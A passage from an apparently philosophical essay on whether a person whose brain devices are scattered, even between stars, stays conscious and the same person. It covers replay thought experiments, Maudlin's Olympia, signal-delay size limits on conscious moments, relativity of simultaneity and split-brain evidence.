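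Gidon and colleagues retold the story using techniques closer to real laboratory methods. They imagine recording every impulse in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. In the first step, a device called a voltage clamp forces each neuron to repeat its recorded activity and overrides all other influences on it. In the second, light blocks the synapses. In the third, surgeons cut out the visual cortex and move it away while the replay continues. The neurons fire identically throughout, and the woman presses the button every time. Someone who thinks that firing alone produces experience has no reason at any step to deny that the experience continues, and after further cuts must accept that a scattered brain is conscious. In this sequence, neurons stop causing each other to fire before any part of the brain is moved.

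Theories of consciousness disagree about when, if ever, the woman loses consciousness. According to Gidon and colleagues, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, implies that she loses it at the first step. They think that several other theories give no reason to say she loses it at any step, including global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Theories that tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field allow it to survive the replay but perhaps not the removal of the visual cortex, since moving the tissue changes the field. These are the only theories in their survey on which distance itself can disrupt consciousness. A defender of such a theory should already have worried about Ana at stage 1, because devices that match her neurons' inputs and outputs need not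 reproduce their field.

Gidon and colleagues also question whether causal connection needs to be restored. If a device replayed the recorded activity of every cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood, although its cells no longer influenced one another, and they ask why a brain should be different. The answer depends on whether experience is more like pumping or more like a conversation. Two people who read out the two halves of a transcript in separate rooms produce every word of a conversation without having one, because neither is answering the other. If having experiences together consists partly in interaction, a replay would lose it too. The comparison does not prove that experience is like a conversation, but anyone who denies that it is has to accept the ending of Zuboff's story.

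The two views might lead to different predictions about patients. Electrodes in the visual cortex can give blind people some visual experience. Gidon and colleagues suggest that if consciousness needs neurons to influence one another, controlling more of the cortex with a device would improve the experience only up to a point, and beyond that the experience would shrink. Because the device would control only part of the brain, the patient could perhaps notice and report the loss, which the woman in the full replay could not do.

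### Maudlin's Olympia

Causal connection includes two things that usually go together: one neuron makes another fire, and the second would have behaved differently if the first had. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) separates them in an argument against computational theories of consciousness, which hold that a system has experiences because it runs the right program.

Maudlin answers Zuboff in a footnote. In a working brain, neuron B may be such that it would not have fired if neuron A had not fired. When cartridges drive both, B fires whatever A does. A program specifies what a system would do even in circumstances that never arise, so the scattered neurons do not run the program that the brain ran. A computational theorist can therefore dismiss Zuboff's baths. But Maudlin thinks this requirement about what would have happened is still too weak.

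Suppose Klara is a clockwork machine running a program that, on some computational theory, produces a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Maudlin takes one run and rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, whose working part is an arm that moves along the row and fills or empties each trough just as Klara did. Because the arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain, Olympia is only replaying the run, and a computational theorist should deny that it has a toothache.

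Maudlin then adds machinery to handle the other possible inputs. At each trough he puts a float chained to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still in the state that Klara would have reached at that point. If a trough had different contents, its float would move, unblock the copy and shut down the arm, and the copy would continue the computation correctly. Olympia now responds as the program requires to every possible input, so it runs the program. Yet on the original input no float or copy moves, and the arm travels along the row exactly as before. The theory thus implies that Olympia has a toothache only when the idle machinery is attached, although the same physical events occur with or without it. It also implies that the toothache would end if a thin piece of metal hung between the motionless gears of each copy, not touching them but placed to jam them if they were released.

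Maudlin finds this incredible because he thinks that what someone experiences at a time depends on the physical activity at that time. He asks how the rest of the system could know that the metal was there. This sounds like what Zuboff's friends keep asking, but the metal changes neither what happens nor what causes it, whereas a cartridge replaces the cause of every impulse that used to cross the gap. Maudlin also remarks that a pain is a unified event, which suggests that whatever produces it must be connected, presumably by causes. He concludes that the active causal links between parts matter, and that facts about what would have happened cannot replace them.

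Several replies try to defend the computational theory by showing that Olympia does not perform the computation in question. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that in a genuine computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does, which is not true of Olympia. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the actual computing. Colin Klein's objection, which *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) summarises, is that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, a device that receives ready-made answers from an outside source. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require a match between machine and program to hold across inputs and disturbances, which rules out a bare recording. They also require the states in the match to be real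 divisions in the machine's own workings. It is doubtful that Olympia meets this second requirement, because Maudlin defines each of its states as either a state of an unblocked Klara or a position of the arm, and it is hard to see what these have in common apart from his definition.

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a network of five neurons with two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, whereas red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it with a clamp that injects current only when a neuron departs from the recording. Under red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. Under green light, it injected nothing and the neurons drove one another as they did without it, but no other light could have produced a different response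 while the clamp was on. If consciousness depends on the network being able to respond differently to other light, then switching on the clamp can change or remove consciousness even when the clamp injects no current.

Gidon and colleagues treat this result as a paradox for computational theories. Integrated information theory also implies that the clamp reduces consciousness, but its defenders can accept this because they tie consciousness to what a system has the power to do. An observation by Klein, reported in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), suggests instead that the clamp would not reduce consciousness. Anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, so blocking neurons that would have stayed silent anyway should make no difference.

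The dispute over actual causes and alternatives does not need settling for Ana, because dispersal leaves both in place.

| Case | Does activity in one part actually affect the next step elsewhere? | Would the outcome have differed if that activity had? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's devices, far apart with working links | Yes | Yes |
| Zuboff's programmed cartridges | No | No |
| Maudlin's Olympia on the original input | No, the arm moves regardless of the troughs | Yes, a copy of Klara would take over |
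| The 2025 clamp with green light | Yes | No, the clamp would correct any change |

Maudlin allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious if its parts still acted on one another in the right pattern. Replacing a nerve fibre with a laser link is the same sort of change.

The difference between linkage and replay also matters for whether Ana still exists. Psychological continuity requires later mental states to result from earlier ones. If engineers drove her scattered devices with a script they had written, her apparent memories would come from the script, not from her experiences. A recording of her own past activity would have the right source, but she could never respond to anything new while it played. With working links, she can form an intention, act on it and remember it later, even though the devices involved are thousands of kilometres apart.

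### Where a scattered person is

People may resist the idea of a dispersed Ana partly because they cannot say where she would be. In *Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978), a man also called Dennett must retrieve a warhead buried a mile beneath Tulsa. Its radiation harms only brain tissue, so surgeons leave his brain in a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. They describe this as merely stretching the nerves. Afterwards he stands in front of the vat and tries to think "here I am, in the vat", but he cannot make himself mean it.

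Dennett names his brain Yorick and his body Hamlet, and considers three answers to the question of where he is. The first is that he is wherever Hamlet is, which he rejects because if two people swapped brains, each would seem to go with their own brain. The second is that he is wherever Yorick is, but he seems plainly to be outside the vat and thinking about lunch. If he robbed a bank and the state locked up only Yorick, he would consider himself free. The third is that he is wherever his point of view is. That would make it strangely hard to be wrong about one's own location, and people who work remote-controlled mechanical hands can feel as if they were inside a sealed chamber when they are not.

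On the flight to Tulsa he settles on a fourth answer, that he is in two places at once, like someone standing with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. The truer this seems to him, the less he finds the question matters. This is a sensible view of Ana too. Her parts are in many places, and if they serve a single pair of eyes, her point of view may be at the eyes. Once someone knows both facts, there seems to be nothing more to learn about where she is, and neither fact determines whether she exists.

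The radio links then fail one by one, and he loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and his sight. When the last link breaks, he seems to find himself disembodied in Houston, and he jokes that his soul must have travelled there at the speed of light. Nothing needs to have travelled, because he had parts in two cities and lost the part in one of them, and his sense of where he was changed some minutes later. Hundreds of kilometres made little difference while the links worked, but on his first visit to the vat he collapsed at once when he switched off his brain's transmitter, even though he was standing beside it.

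An animalist will reject the reasoning about swapped brains, as the earlier discussion of transplants showed. On that view, the man might go with the living body to Tulsa and die there, even if Yorick, his brain, survived. But the animalist's verdict depends on which thing is the organism and whether it stays alive, not on the length of the radio link.

Back in Houston, the man learns that the technicians have built Hubert, a computer duplicate of his brain, Yorick, and have fed both the same signals. The two give identical outputs, and he can switch his new body from one to the other without noticing. Each responds to its input rather than following a script, but neither affects the other. When their activity diverges slightly, one of them ends up as a helpless passenger in a body that the other controls. Being close together and having matching activity did not make them one lasting mind.

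### Counting by minds or by bodies

Dennett's story separates a brain from its body, while *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) imagines a creature whose brain is itself spread out. Supersquids, sea creatures on a distant planet, have most of their brain distributed among a thousand tentacles, and light signals connect its parts. They can detach the tentacles and send them hunting across the ocean while the signals keep their thinking almost undisturbed. Supersquids write, argue about philosophy and report a single stream of experience. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist who denies that they are conscious because of the gaps between their parts is showing a prejudice, which he calls "contiguism".

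The supersquids' reports would not convince someone who doubts that behaviour is good evidence of consciousness. They are at least better evidence than the button press in the replay experiment, because they depend on what the roving tentacles are doing. The case also shows that physical closeness does little to determine which parts belong to the same mind. One supersquid's tentacles can be on opposite sides of a bay and mingle with those of other supersquids, yet each animal's thoughts stay private because it uses its own wavelength.

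Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, apply the point to counting persons. They hold that gaps in space are irrelevant if signals cross them without meaningful delay. The rival Body View counts persons by counting bodies. In one of their examples, an orbiting computer is linked to two hundred robots. If the computer has a body, there are 201 persons on the Body View, however closely the machines think together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume without argument that the Body View is false, because they are interested in persons as thinking beings.

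Defenders of the Body View must say what counts as Ana's body once engineers have moved her devices apart. If a body must be all in one piece, each device is a separate body, and the view implies that billions of persons came into existence when the engineers unpacked them. If a body can have gaps, something other than closeness must make the scattered devices one body, most obviously the fact that they work together through their links. The Body View would then give the same count as Schwitzgebel and Nelson. An animalist avoids the dilemma by counting only living organisms, but on that view Ana did not go with the devices when they left her skull, however short the distance they moved.

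## Signal delay and the largest possible conscious moment

So far, every signal between Ana's devices has arrived exactly on time, which is possible only over short distances. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal took one millisecond to pass between two of Ana's neurons, a laser pulse can replace it over 300 kilometres at most. Over longer distances the signal arrives late, and the pattern of activity changes unless engineers slow all the devices to match.

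In a mailing-list exchange about minds the size of planets, Paul Hughes argued that two distant centres of one mind would diverge while signals crossed between them, and that a mind spanning stars was therefore impossible. Clemmensen (1997), in *Re: goo prophylaxis*, replied that a nerve impulse takes about as long to cross a brain as light takes to cross a star. This understates light's crossing time by a factor of about 300. At 10 metres per second, an impulse crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 15 milliseconds, while light takes more than four seconds to cross the Sun. In 15 milliseconds light travels about 4,500 kilometres, so a mind linked by light could be as wide as a continent before its delays exceeded those in a brain.

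### A size limit from a round trip

Many theories hold that a brain forms each conscious moment over a short window of time, which perception experiments put at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) calls the length of this window θ and works out how large a system can be if its parts must affect one another within that time.

Suppose two devices a distance *d* apart have to exchange signals within one moment. The first sends a signal, the second answers, and the answer must get back within θ. If no signal travels faster than *v*, each leg takes at least *d*/*v*. Therefore

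2*d*/*v* ≤ θ, which gives *d* ≤ *v*θ/2.

The size of the whole system depends on which devices have to exchange signals directly. If every device must do so with every other, the two that are farthest apart must too, and the diameter *D* is at most *v*θ/2. If each device exchanges signals only with a central hub, each can be up to *v*θ/2 from the hub, so two devices on opposite sides can be *v*θ apart. In general, let *h* be the number of links on the shortest route between the two devices that are most links apart. Since each link can span at most *v*θ/2,

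*D* ≤ κ*v*θ, where κ = *h*/2.

So κ is 1 for a hub and ½ for all-to-all exchange. If the window is 20 milliseconds and nerve signals travel at 10 metres per second, the limit is 20 centimetres for a hub and 10 centimetres for all-to-all exchange. A human brain, about 15 centimetres across, would be within the first limit but exceed the second. With a window of 50 milliseconds, it would be within both limits.

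The formula limits the size of a conscious moment only when combined with a theory about which parts must exchange signals with each other, because κ grows with the number of links. Suppose Ana's 86 billion devices formed a long line in which each had to exchange signals only with its neighbours. With a 50-millisecond window and links at light speed, neighbours could be 7,500 kilometres apart. About 5.4 billion such links would reach from the Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to it, 4.24 light-years away. The formula would therefore permit a single 50-millisecond moment stretching between the two stars, although neither end could affect the other for more than four years.

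Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, states a condition without this loophole. The round trip between *any* two parts that a theory treats as essential to unity must fit within the window, whatever route the signals take. When it no longer fits, the result is what Sendall calls a "coherence timeout", in which every part still works but signals return too late. For the line of devices, this condition gives the same limit as all-to-all exchange, because a signal must get from one end to the other and back within the window.

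### The assumptions behind the limit

Bennett's argument relies on two assumptions, which together he calls Chord. The first is that all the "ingredients" of the experience are present at some instant in the window. An ingredient is a physical fact, such as the firing of a particular group of neurons. The second is that the parts carrying the ingredients exchange signals in both directions before the window closes. The weaker alternative, which he calls Arpeggio, drops both assumptions and requires only that each ingredient occur at some time in the window. The names come from music, where an arpeggio is a chord whose notes are played one after another.

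Arpeggio requires each ingredient to be present at some time during the window, while Chord requires all of them to be present at the same time. Bennett's companion paper, *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026), illustrates the difference with a system that passes through state *a* and then state *b*. One ingredient is present in states *a* and *c*, the other in states *b* and *c*. The system satisfies Arpeggio because both ingredients occur during the window, but it fails Chord because it never enters *c*, the only state in which they occur together.

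*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* describes Arpeggio as the weaker criterion, whereas *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says it is not a weaker version of Chord. Both descriptions are defensible. Arpeggio's condition is easier to meet, but Arpeggio also includes the claim that some experienced moments are spread across time, which contradicts Chord.

Bennett supports the first assumption with findings about the brain. The rhythms of distant areas of cortex lock together for a moment when people consciously see a briefly shown stimulus, but not when they miss it, even though local activity can be much the same. In non-dreaming sleep, a magnetic pulse applied to one area causes a strong response there that does not spread. Bennett says that such findings do not prove his assumption, and he treats Chord as a working hypothesis. The findings are better evidence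 for the second assumption, because they show areas influencing one another when people are conscious, and areas whose rhythms are locked need not all be in the required state at one instant.

The second assumption also fits recurrent processing theory, which holds that conscious perception requires signals to flow both forward and back between brain areas. Bennett also cites global workspace theory, but the broadcast in that theory only has to travel outward. If signals only had to get from a hub to every part within the window, the limit would be 2*v*θ, twice as large. That would matter if Ana's devices were placed around the Earth, but would make little difference if they were placed around different stars.

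The derivation of the limit uses only the second assumption. Bennett presents the limit as a consequence of Chord as a whole, but no step in the round-trip argument relies on there being an instant at which all the ingredients are present. Someone who rejects the first assumption and keeps the second gets the same limit.

### The simulation and the primate brains

To see how unity would break down near the limit, Bennett modelled sites spaced around a circle of diameter *D*. Each message took the time needed to cover the distance at speed *v*, plus a random delay that was usually tiny but occasionally long. A window counted as a success only if every required round trip finished before the window closed. Bennett varied the number of sites from 10 to 80 and the average random delay from zero to 2 per cent of the window.

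The proportion of failed windows reached one half when *D*/*v*θ was between 0.86 and 1.00 with a hub, and between 0.41 and 0.50 with all-to-all exchange, depending on the settings. The theoretical limits are 1 and 0.5. Random delays explain the shortfall, since with 80 sites at least one message is likely to be late. The model therefore suggests that a mind that needs completed round trips would lose its unity abruptly, slightly before it reached the theoretical size. It is not evidence that minds need round trips, because Bennett built that requirement into his definition of success.

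He also used published estimates by Kimberley Phillips and colleagues of how long a signal takes to cross the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. They based the estimates on the thickness of the fibres in 15 primates of 14 species. Any conscious moment that involves both halves must last at least as long as the crossing. For fibres of median thickness, the crossing took more than 25 milliseconds in four of the 15 animals, so a round trip would have taken more than 50. For the fastest fibres, it took more than 5 milliseconds in ten of the animals.

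The heaviest brain in the sample had 148 times the mass of the lightest, but its crossing time was only a little over three times as long. A brain that much heavier is roughly five times as wide, so faster fibres probably make up part of the difference. These figures give the delays that a window has to accommodate, but testing the bound would also require a separate measurement of the window in the same animals. Operations that cut the corpus callosum give more direct evidence about whether unity depends on it.

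### How far apart Ana's devices can be

Ana's links carry signals at about 300,000 kilometres per second, some 30 million times faster than a nerve fibre at 10 metres per second. If her window remains 50 milliseconds, her devices can be up to about 15,000 kilometres apart if they communicate through a hub, or 7,500 if they all exchange signals directly. In glass fibre, where light is about a third slower, these distances fall to 10,000 and 5,000. Opposite points on the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, so a mind running at normal speed could cover a continent but not span the whole planet by cable.

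The time equipment spends processing signals also uses up part of the window. Bennett considers a person whose brain is linked to an external processor with a round trip of 10 milliseconds, which fits inside a window of 20 to 50 milliseconds. If a slow network pushed the round trip past the window, he expects the person and the processor would become two systems taking turns.

For larger distances, the table gives the shortest window that would allow a single moment. It also shows how long 80 years of Ana's experience would take if engineers slowed all her devices until a 50-millisecond moment filled the hub window.

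| Distance spanned | Shortest window, hub halfway | Shortest window, all-to-all | Time needed for 80 years of experience, with a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km along the surface | 67 milliseconds | 133 milliseconds | About 107 years |
| Earth to Moon, 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | About 2,000 years |
| Earth to Sun, 150 million km | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes | About 800,000 years |
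| Sun to Proxima Centauri, 4.24 light-years | 4.24 years | 8.5 years | About 200 billion years |

The figures for a hub assume a relay exactly halfway. If Ana's devices were only on the Earth and the Moon, the two sites would have to exchange signals directly, and the window would have to last at least 2.6 seconds.

At the interstellar scale, one second of experience would take about 85 years, and an ordinary lifetime would take 200 billion years, some 15 times the present age of the universe. Ana might notice nothing unusual about her own thoughts, because every process in her would have slowed by the same factor. To her, signals between the stars would seem as quick as signals across a room. A reader commenting on Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* makes the same point, that light would seem to travel faster to slowed minds.

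Henson considered the opposite case, in which people copied into computers speed themselves up. At a million times human speed, a reply from a spacecraft ten light-years away would take 20 million years of the listener's experience. To converse with no more than two seconds of felt delay, people would have to stay within 300 metres of one another. A single mind's 50-millisecond window would shrink to 50 nanoseconds, and the limit for a hub would be 15 metres.

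### Whether the window can be lengthened

Any distance satisfies *D* ≤ κ*v*θ if the window θ is long enough, so the bound would exclude nothing if one could choose θ freely. Bennett replies that the window depends on the mechanism that binds an experience together, such as a loop of signals between brain areas, and that anyone who proposes a long window must identify and measure such a mechanism.

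He also proposes a ceiling. Suppose the ingredients of a moment overlap because each, once present, lasts until the window closes. The window then cannot be longer than τ, the lifetime of the shortest-lived ingredient, and a unified moment is possible only if

*D*/(κ*v*) ≤ θ ≤ τ.

Bennett estimates that a state of the cortex lasts roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, which gives a size limit large enough for a human brain. For an ant colony, a signal speed of a centimetre per second and pheromone patterns lasting about 10,000 seconds would give a limit of 100 metres. A colony 10 metres across would be within that limit, though he doubts that such slow, collective patterns are the right kind of ingredient. The limit is also conditional, because Chord requires only one instant of overlap, and accurate timing could produce that without long-lasting ingredients.

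Engineers could lengthen Ana's window in two ways. The first is to leave her devices running at normal speed and count everything that happens in 4.24 years as one moment. Each region would pass through more than two billion of its own 50-millisecond windows in that time. Nothing in the devices would correspond to the longer window, so it would be only a way of describing the events.

Alternatively, the engineers could slow every device so that each holds its state until the others' signals arrive. This lengthens τ along with θ and preserves the whole pattern of causes at a slower pace. If Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is true and speed alone does not matter, Ana's experience should be the same. Someone who ties experience to living tissue, or to processes with a fixed duration, can disagree. But the engineers would have built a mechanism that takes 4.24 years to complete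 a moment, so the objection that Bennett has merely stipulated a window would not apply.

If unity requires exchange, then all of Ana's devices can therefore stay within one conscious moment as they move between stars only if they run more slowly. At normal speed, the regional groups will have to carry on separately, as they do at stage 3.

### One instant across light-years

In special relativity, two events in different places can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another who is moving relative to the first. Hartle (2008), in *The Physics of 'Now'*, uses the standard formula. If one observer finds the events separated by a time Δ*t* and a distance Δ*x*, an observer moving at speed *V* along the line between them finds a time difference of

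Δ*t*′ = γ(Δ*t* − *V*Δ*x*/*c*²), where γ = 1/√(1 − *V*²/*c*²) and *c* is the speed of light.

The relativity of simultaneity has a negligible effect inside a skull, because light crosses a brain in less than a nanosecond and experience takes something like a tenth of a second to change. Between stars the effect is large. Suppose two devices 4.24 light-years apart change state at the same instant according to someone standing beside one of them. For someone walking past at 1.4 metres per second towards the other device, the two changes happen about 0.6 seconds apart, which is twelve times the length of a 50-millisecond window.

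Hartle argues that a shared "now" is only an approximation. It works for observers who move slowly relative to one another and are close enough that the time light takes to travel between them is short compared with the time each needs to take in a new image of its surroundings, about a tenth of a second for people. He imagines a newscaster at the centre of a galactic empire who wants to report the day's events. News from a planet 60,000 light-years away is 60,000 years old by the galaxy's clocks, but for some fast-moving observers the events happened within the last 24 hours. The newscaster could adopt one standard of simultaneity, as Global Positioning System satellites do by all using the time of a clock at sea level.

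Such a convention is useful for broadcasting, but it is hard to see how it could unite experiences. Pruss (2017), in *Special Relativity and physicalism*, considers a related argument against physicalism, the view that mental events are physical. Whether someone feels cold while seeing a red cube does not seem to depend on the observer, whereas whether two physical events in different places are simultaneous does. The argument concludes that perceptions are not physical events. Gómez Emilsson, in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, concludes instead that whatever binds an experience together must be a physical feature on which all observers agree, and suggests the topology of fields.

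Pruss does not think the argument against physicalism is strong, because a physicalist can say that experienced time differs from physical time. He imagines a world with four dimensions of space, in which someone lays out Napoleon's whole life along the fourth. The whole copy exists at one physical instant but has the same pattern of causes as the original. A philosopher who identifies a mind with its causal organisation would plausibly say that the copy has Napoleon's mental life, including its order in time. One reader objected that causes may need real time to operate, so the copy might not have the right causes. Slowed-down Ana is a safer example of the same idea, because her devices do act on one another over time.

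Two events can be simultaneous for all observers only if they share a location. Sinhababu (2023), in *Qualia share their correlates' locations*, uses this to argue that an experience is located wherever its physical basis is. If that is right, an experience whose basis stretches between two stars stretches between them too. There is then no observer-independent fact about which momentary events at one end are simultaneous with those at the other, so no choice of moment for the experience will hold for every observer.

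This is a problem for Bennett's first assumption as he formulates it. His companion paper represents time as a single numbered sequence of states of the whole environment and treats events as simultaneous when they share a number. Under relativity, there is no unique sequence of this kind across light-years.

Long-lasting states partly solve this problem. Suppose two lamps are 4.24 light-years apart and at rest relative to each other. If both are on for the same second by their own synchronised clocks, an observer moving at a tenth of the speed of light along the line between them will find that one went out about five months before the other came on. If both are on for the same five years, every steadily moving observer will find a time when both are on. The same is true of any two lamps that are on together for at least as long as light takes to travel between them. The slowed-down Ana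 could meet this condition if her devices held their states for long enough, and all observers would then agree that her ingredients were present together.

Relativity doesn't affect the second assumption. If a device sends out a signal and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later by its own clock, every observer agrees that the clock measured 4 milliseconds. Sendall therefore defines the window by a clock that travels with the system. The size limit follows from the round trip alone, so it holds even if there is no fact about what is happening "now" at the far end of Ana's mind.

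### If the weaker condition is enough

Under Arpeggio, there is no largest conscious moment. Ana's devices could run at full speed around different stars, and her experience would remain unified if each ingredient occurred somewhere within the window. Bennett points out that with no restriction on what counts as an ingredient or on the window's length, a river, a weather system or an old rock could also be conscious. He rules these out by also requiring that a conscious system be able to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events.

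That addition helps to decide which systems are conscious, but it does not explain why one experience belongs with another. Suppose Ana sees red in one city and, within the same 50 milliseconds, a stranger hears a bell in another. Timing alone gives no reason to group Ana's seeing with her own hearing rather than the stranger's. Something else must link the experiences that belong together, and causal exchange is the obvious candidate. Zuboff's scattered neurons raised the same difficulty, because once causal connections were no longer required, the activity needed for any experience was already present in ordinary heads.

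An intermediate view keeps only one of Chord's two assumptions. It holds that the parts of a unified experience must exchange signals but need not all be in the right state at one instant. This avoids the problem with simultaneity and still excludes the stranger's bell. On this view, a processor that performs one operation at a time might also host an experience whose ingredients require several parts to be active together, which Chord rules out however quickly the processor cycles through them. Ana's devices operate in parallel, so for her the two views differ only when distance makes "one instant" ambiguous, and they imply the same maximum size.

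Experiments could help decide between these views. Bennett suggests looking for time windows in which every ingredient occurs but never all at once, and checking whether the signs of a unified moment persist. If they do, the first assumption is wrong for those signs. To test the second, one could change only which parts of an engineered system must exchange signals, leaving the parts in place. Replacing a hub with all-to-all exchange should halve the size at which unity fails. Both tests rely on measurable signs such as reports or synchronised activity, so they test access unity directly but phenomenal unity only indirectly.

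### Unity at a moment and identity over time

Bennett's bound applies to a single moment of experience, so it does not settle whether the person having it is the same person who went to sleep the night before. In dreamless sleep, a person may have no unified experience and still exist. The replica on Mars in Parfit's teletransporter case could have perfectly unified experiences from its first second, and people could still disagree about whether it was the traveller.

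Sendall says a failure of unity might be called a "pseudo-death", but only in the sense that the system no longer meets a particular theory's test for being one subject. The system may pass the test again later, after an interval in which nothing passed it. In Sendall's view, such facts do not settle questions of personal identity and survival.

The theories of identity therefore respond differently when Ana's devices exceed the limit. On the phenomenal continuity view, losing unity matters a great deal, because it may leave no single stream for her to follow. The causal links that psychological continuity requires can take years to form. Devices near Proxima Centauri could receive a memory 4.24 years after devices near the Sun sent it, keep it and act on it, even if the two groups had never shared a moment of experience. Hughes's worry that distant centres might develop different wills is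 about psychological continuity, since it concerns how far their characters diverge between messages. The limit is irrelevant to an animalist, who thinks Ana never went with the devices.

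## What divided and joined human brains show

Signal delay limits how far apart the parts of a mind can be if they have to exchange signals within a moment. The most direct evidence about how much they have to exchange comes from people in whom surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and from one pair of twins whose brains grew joined.

### The operation and the classic tests

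The corpus callosum links the brain's two hemispheres with at least 200 million nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy so that a seizure on one side cannot spread to the other. The first patients had the operation in Rochester, New York, in 1939. Rosen (2018) recounts in *One Brain. Two Minds?* that the patients seemed much the same afterwards, and for two decades many researchers accepted that the cut made little difference.

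By giving information to one hemisphere at a time, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found effects in the 1960s that earlier tests had missed. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point where a person is looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually does the talking. To reach one hemisphere, the experimenter asks the patient to look at a central point and briefly flashes a picture to one side of it. The patient can name a picture that appears on the right. When one appears on the left, the patient often reports seeing nothing, yet the left hand can pick out the matching object from a group.

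Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) quotes the psychologist Michael Miller, who describes a patient holding a comb with their eyes closed. The patient can name the comb if it is in their right hand. If it is in their left hand, they cannot name it, but will run it through their hair when told to use it.

Some demonstrations look like two people cooperating. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and had no idea why. In another test, the experimenters flashed a digit to Joe's right hemisphere. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down for "higher" or "lower", until he reached the right answer. One explanation is that one conscious agent was helping another. De Haan and colleagues point out that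 Joe may instead have known the digit and needed the game to find the word.

In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, a series of Brains Blog posts about her book, Elizabeth Schechter compares split-brain patients' answers with replies to several messages. If each reply showed that its writer understood only one message, and not what the messages meant together, you would suspect that different people were answering. One patient saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

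### What still crosses between the hemispheres

Outside the laboratory, patients usually behave like anyone else and say they feel unchanged. Even in the laboratory the separation is incomplete. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute about these patients, agree on several exceptions. Patients can usually tell whether two line segments on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended. They can see two dots, one on each side, as a single moving dot. Every patient tested so far can report, in words or with either hand, that something appeared anywhere in the visual field and where it was. A patient who once said "nothing" may therefore have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

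There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The surgery leaves connections below the cortex intact, including midbrain structures that process the location of things in both halves of the visual field. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, so the hemisphere that saw the stimulus may be moving the hand on that side. The third is *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere picks up information from something the other makes the body do, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face.

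The patient LB shows how effective such a strategy can be. He could name any digit from 2 to 9 that an experimenter flashed to his right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number stood out. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *Unifying control over the body* and say it is unclear whether the information passed through tiny muscle movements or through connections deep in the brain. Either way, his correct answers would have looked like direct access to the digit if nobody had timed them.

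### One agent with divided perception

In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues challenged the idea that a divided brain contains two conscious agents. If one agent saw only the left side and controlled only the left hand, and the other saw only the right side and controlled speech and the right hand, a patient's accuracy for each side should depend on how they responded. Earlier researchers had described this pattern but had not measured its size.

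Pinto's team tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut at least ten years earlier. Both detected stimuli on either side of the visual field almost perfectly and located them far more accurately than chance, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. Only one patient was given further tests. He could compare two pictures on the same side but not on opposite sides. He named pictures better on the right and matched them better on the left, regardless of how he responded. He was more confident when he was correct, which the team took as a sign that he was conscious of what he reported.

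Pinto and his colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery had divided perception without creating a second conscious perceiver. Pinto estimated that the patients' hemispheres exchange perhaps one bit per second, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017). If he is right about both, a single agent needs very little communication between the halves of its brain.

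Even if a single agent controls the whole body, it may not have all its experiences together. If a conscious subject is defined as a bundle of unified experiences, and the patient never had his experiences of the left and right sides together, there would be two subjects behind his unified behaviour. De Haan and colleagues describe another possibility, in which one person experiences both streams without combining them, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture. A patient who can't compare two pictures lacks access unity but may still have phenomenal unity.

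Volz and Gazzaniga replied that Pinto's team had dismissed cross-cueing too quickly. Pinto's team tracked the patient's eyes while the pictures appeared but not while he responded, so an eye movement could have cued the other hemisphere to the location. Pinto's team had argued that cross-cueing passes too little information and would slow some answers. When the patient responded to coloured circles, his hands were equally fast whichever side the circle was on. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice might have made cues very quick, and that each hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side could also explain the equal speeds. The hand-control explanation doesn't cover spoken responses, for which Pinto's team had not reported reaction times.

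The two groups also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that when the hemisphere that saw a stimulus did not control the response, the patient could report where the stimulus was but not what it was, as they would expect from cross-cueing. Pinto's team reports identification well above chance throughout the visual field, whatever the type of response. The accuracy of identification matters because it is easier to imagine a cue for "upper left" than a cue for one picture among many.

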